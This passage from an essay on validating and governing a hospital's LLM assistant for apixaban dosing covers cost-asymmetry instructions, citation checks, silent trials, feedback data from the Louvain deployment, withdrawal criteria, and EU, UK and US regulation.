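Simply telling the model that a missed overdose is 20 times worse than a false alarm may not work. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction on a different task in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They had four open models classify 768 women as being at high or low risk of diabetes, using three phrasings of the instructions for each model. The instructions ranged from saying that a missed case was 20 times worse than a false alarm to saying the reverse. A model that followed them should lean towards "high" as misses become worse and towards "low" as false alarms do. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing did this.

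The models evidently had the information but didn't combine it reliably. Their internal numbers predicted each woman's risk about as well as standard statistical methods could, and also indicated which mistake the models had been told was worse. With no instruction about which mistake was worse, the smaller Llama model caught 88% of the women who had diabetes and wrongly flagged 51% of the others.

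The models tested, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are old, and they had to give a one-word answer without reasoning first. Current models may do better, but a hospital should still measure how often its assistant misses real problems and how often it raises false alarms, rather than assume that an instruction has set the balance between the two.

### Wording and citations

Lay wording made several models less accurate in earlier experiments, so the hospital should test the assistant on several hundred cases, each written in both clinical and lay language. For example, a doctor's note might give a woman's age, weight, creatinine and heart rhythm, while her daughter writes that Mum's heart flutters, she's down to 48 kilos and her kidney test came back at 1.4. The facts are the same, so the recommended dose should be too. Testers can also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the patient's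 race or a neighbour's opinion that anything under 5 mg is useless. They should run each version several times, because a model's answers vary by chance and a single run could make that variation look like an effect of the wording.

An assistant that answered "2.5 mg" to everything would pass all of these tests. The hospital therefore also needs pairs of cases that differ in one fact that changes the correct answer. If the woman weighed 62 kg, her creatinine clearance would be about 32 mL/min and her European dose would be 5 mg. An assistant that still suggests 2.5 mg is not using her weight.

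For the citation check, a pharmacist gets the patient's facts and the passage the assistant cited, but not the assistant's dose, and works out the dose from them. If she can't, the passage is on the same topic but doesn't support the assistant's dose. If she arrives at a different dose, the citation is worse than none, because doctors are more likely to accept a wrong answer that appears supported. The American prescribing information would pass any check for being real, current and about apixaban, but its dose for this woman is twice the European one.

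### From silent trial to wards

Stored test cases come with their facts already gathered, but data entered on the wards may contain errors, such as a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A silent trial tests the assistant on live patient data without showing its suggestions to the treating team. Every day during the trial, a pharmacist outside that team should compare the suggestions with the doctors' prescriptions. If the comparison reveals a real overdose, the pharmacist should tell the team, even if this affects the trial's results.

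With 60 suitable patients a week, an eight-week silent trial would cover 480, enough to rule out severe error rates above roughly 1 in 160 but not to replace the 3,000 stored cases. The trial's main use is to find common faults in how the assistant gets its information. For each question, the Louvain assistant, for example, takes in up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and only the ten most recent from elsewhere. That selection could easily miss a bleeding ulcer from years ago. The pharmacist should look for such omissions even where the assistant and the doctor agree, since both may have missed the same thing.

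After that, a few pharmacists who already check every dose could use the assistant for a month. Wards would then get it in random order, a few weeks apart, so that the hospital could compare wards that have it with those still waiting. To measure how well doctors review the advice, the hospital would have them record a sample of doses before seeing the suggestion, and would also test them on simulated patients with planted errors.

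The main result should be the share of patients who end up on the right dose. Serious bleeds and strokes will be too few to compare between wards, but someone should investigate each one. If doctors accept nearly all of the assistant's suggestions, including the planted errors, it fails even with an excellent record on stored cases, because the hospital was relying on them to catch its mistakes.

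### What happened to feedback in Brussels

Many hospitals would rely on a thumbs-up button for the remaining assurance, and the Louvain deployment is a good test of that approach. Its assistant runs an open model, Qwen3-235B, on the hospital's own computers and works inside the patient record. After a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, the hospital opened it to doctors, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to look things up, summarise records and draft notes. Clinical decision support accounted for 11%.

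| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | under 1% |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |

Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were more enthusiastic than most staff and knew they were being observed. They conclude that ratings alone are a poor way to supervise such a system, and suggest that hospitals also review a sample of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers.

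User ratings are an unreliable way to find dangerous answers. Suppose that users rated 1% of answers, and that 100 of 20,000 answers were dangerous. If users rated the dangerous answers as rarely as the rest, the hospital would hear about roughly one of them. People probably report bad answers more often than good ones, but most bad answers would still go unreported, partly because doctors can't report errors they haven't noticed.

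Griot and colleagues studied whether staff would adopt the assistant and deliberately did not measure patients' health or time saved. We can therefore infer from its heavy use that staff found it convenient. The researchers acknowledge that we can learn very little from the low number of reported hallucinations.

A pharmacist could review a random sample of 50 of the dosing assistant's suggestions each week. If 2% of doses were wrong, she would have a 98% chance of finding at least one within four weeks. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, her chance would be 18%. The hospital should therefore also review every case in which a patient on apixaban bleeds seriously, has a stroke or needs a drug to reverse its effect.

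### Retesting and withdrawal

At Louvain, staff record which version of the model produced each answer. Before releasing an update to everyone, they test the new model on MedQA and on the hospital's own tasks, then have a group of experienced doctors try it for a fixed period. The doctors' trial and the hospital's own tasks are sensible checks, but a good MedQA score is weak evidence that the model will answer questions about apixaban correctly.

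The dosing assistant has a better test, a set of 3,000 cases with known answers. The hospital can run a new version on them overnight, and the panel needs to review only the cases where the dose has changed. If 2% have changed, that is 60 cases. The hospital should keep the cases secret from the supplier and replace some each year, so that neither training nor repeated tuning can fit the model to them. It should run a smaller set every day to catch changes that the supplier didn't announce. It should also retest the assistant when there is new prescribing information or a new laboratory system, even if the model is the same.

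The hospital should decide beforehand when to switch the assistant off:

- the model or its document collection changes without notice
- a reviewer confirms a severe error that a safeguard should have prevented
- missed or false alarms exceed their limits over a month
- nobody has done the weekly review for two weeks

A named person must be able to switch the assistant off at night without a committee's approval. Staff also need to keep practising with the old calculator, or switching the assistant off could itself be dangerous.

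### What European law requires

The EU has no direct equivalent of the FDA's exemption for software that doctors can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs treatment decisions is normally at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices in these classes need approval from an outside assessor. A hospital that builds a device for its own patients does not need this approval if nothing equivalent on the market meets their needs, but the device must still meet the safety requirements. The Louvain hospital used this route and notified the Belgian regulator of its assistant, which it considers a class IIa device. An assistant that suggests doses of a blood thinner could well belong in a higher class.

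The EU AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, such as technical documentation, logs and human oversight. An amending law that postponed these duties came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to a summary by the European Parliament, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (originally 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (originally 2 August 2027).

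Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the stand-alone group covers fields such as employment, education and migration, so a program that runs by itself does not necessarily belong to it. Medical devices come under product safety law, so the later date should apply to the dosing assistant. Systems on the market before that date get a grace period.

Device makers wanted to be subject only to medical device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise rejected this, so the AI Act will apply as well, except perhaps to some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. A separate proposal from the European Commission's health department would remove medical AI from the Act's high-risk rules altogether. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the European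 Parliament voted on the amending law, describes this proposal as still under negotiation. A hospital that buys an assistant now should therefore write the assurance it needs into the contract rather than wait for the Act to require it.

### Britain's rules and the plan to change them

In England, two NHS clinical safety standards come closest to requiring the hazard list described above. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Manufacturers and user organisations must each appoint a clinician responsible for safety, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a documented argument, based on evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards predate language models and don't specify how many cases to test or what error rate is too high.

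The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain, where many AI products reach the market as class I devices, the lowest risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that a national commission set up by the MHRA found that this leaves people with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. In MHRA research published earlier in 2026, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance.

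The commission heard from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), its proposals include monitoring devices throughout their working life and letting the public look up their safety information. It also wants the MHRA to authorise new models in stages, with each model first working under close supervision and gaining fuller authorisation based on its performance.

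Two less striking proposals would be just as useful for the dosing assistant. Manufacturers could get planned changes to a model approved in advance, and contracts would set out which risk controls the supplier and the hospital must each provide. The commission hopes this will stop frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on regulating AI, but this does not yet change the law (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The MHRA has meanwhile opened a third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out ways to regulate AI devices, and this phase will focus on safety once devices are in use (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

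### Advice for American hospitals

For American hospitals whose tools fall under the FDA's exemption, guidance is mostly voluntary. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise them to set up a governance structure, test tools locally and monitor them according to risk, checking a tool that informs clinical decisions more often than one that helps with paperwork. The two organizations also want suppliers to tell hospitals about updates that might call for an extra check, and hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body. Because that body would see reports from many hospitals, it could recognize a rare error, such as a strange apixaban dose, that each hospital might dismiss after seeing it once.

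In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certificate for responsible use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it is voluntary and open to hospitals the Joint Commission does not accredit. The certificate covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training, but does not validate any AI product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, so a certified hospital could still have an assistant that gives the wrong dose. At about the same time, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published playbooks that more than 100 healthcare organisations helped to develop.

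| | EU device rules | NHS standards in England | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law | Required in the NHS | Voluntary |
| Hazards | Risk management throughout the product's life | Hazard log and safety case | Risk and bias assessment |
| Evidence of performance | Clinical evaluation for the stated use | Evidence that supports the safety case | Questions to suppliers and local testing |
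| Model changes | Assessment of significant changes | Updated safety case | Extra checks when needed |
| Maximum rate of severe errors | No general figure | No general figure | No general figure |

There is no general figure for a tolerable error rate, which makes sense because a rate that is tolerable for flu jab reminders would be reckless for blood thinners. But someone has to choose a figure for each use, and at present it is usually either the supplier who does so or nobody.

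### The cost of waiting

The whole programme might take the hospital six months. If the panel's three experts spend three minutes each on every stored case, the panel alone needs 450 hours. Supporters of faster adoption can fairly object that patients may come to harm in the meantime because clinicians lack a useful tool.

Suppose a hospital treats 3,000 patients a year and the assistant would prevent serious harm to one in 500 of them. Delaying its use for six months of testing would then leave three patients seriously harmed who could have been protected. If the assistant would instead cause serious harm to one in 500, the same delay would spare three patients. Before testing, the hospital doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. The large Kenyan trial could not establish that its tool made patients healthier, so it would be rash to assume that the assistant would prevent harm.

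Many doctors already consult chatbots on their phones, which strengthens the objection to long testing. A hospital that spends six months testing its own assistant may prolong the use of tools it has not tested at all. It can reduce this problem by releasing the assistant in stages. A version that finds the patient's weight, kidney results and current drugs, and shows them next to the dosing passage, could go live after the citation checks and a short silent trial. The doctor would still work out the dose. Suggested doses and alarms would come later, once the assistant had passed the tests for severe errors. The hospital should not cut monitoring to save time, because with less testing beforehand it will have to learn more from real patients.

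### Sharing the work with independent evaluators

Few hospitals have 3,000 suitable records or 450 spare hours of specialists' time. Louvain's server cost $400,000, although Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on equipment costing under $50,000. If every hospital had to do everything itself, only large ones could carry out the assurance work, and the others would have to use the tools untested or not use them at all.

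An independent evaluator could collect cases from many hospitals and test each version of a model once for severe errors, wording and citations. NOHARM has shown that academics can compare many systems on the same clinical cases. Each hospital would still need its own silent trial, rollout and monitoring, since an outsider can't tell whether that hospital's computers send the model the right patient weight.

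The evaluator would have to keep its cases secret, publish failures as well as passes, and take no money that depends on the result. Charging every supplier a fee set by the regulator would be better than letting suppliers choose who tests them. The public dispute over whether specialised tools beat general models is a good reason to have such a body, because each side's study used questions from its own users. The main risk is that suppliers would learn to do well on the evaluator's tests and neglect everything else, so it would constantly need new cases.

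### Licensing a model like a clinician

Others would go further and license models much as medical boards license doctors. Britain's L-plates and the FDA's suggestion of assessing products somewhat like trainees are steps in that direction. The comparison is useful in some ways. A junior doctor passes exams, then works under supervision, gradually does more on her own, and can lose her licence, but she doesn't have to explain which neurons produced a diagnosis.

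An exam for a person can be fairly short because human abilities tend to go together. If a doctor can diagnose a rare heart condition from a graph, the examiners can safely assume that she would notice if the graph were missing. Leading models have passed the exam without detecting that the graph was missing. Models therefore need far more testing than doctors do, which is feasible because a model can work through 3,000 cases overnight.

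A supplier can also replace a model after it has been tested and keep the same name, which cannot happen with a doctor. A licence should therefore cover one version for one stated use. The apixaban assistant's licence would not cover warfarin, and a new version would need at least the retest.

A medical board can also punish a doctor, and fear of losing her livelihood may make her more careful. A model has no livelihood, so the duties and penalties would have to fall on the company that sells it and the hospital that uses it.

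A language model's mistakes also spread differently from a doctor's. A doctor who has learned the wrong rule for apixaban might give the wrong dose to a few dozen patients a year, and colleagues who learned the rule elsewhere might correct her. If 100 hospitals used the same assistant, a faulty update could affect its advice to 6,000 patients in a week, and every colleague's assistant would have the same fault. Whoever licenses a model must therefore be able to suspend it in every hospital at once.
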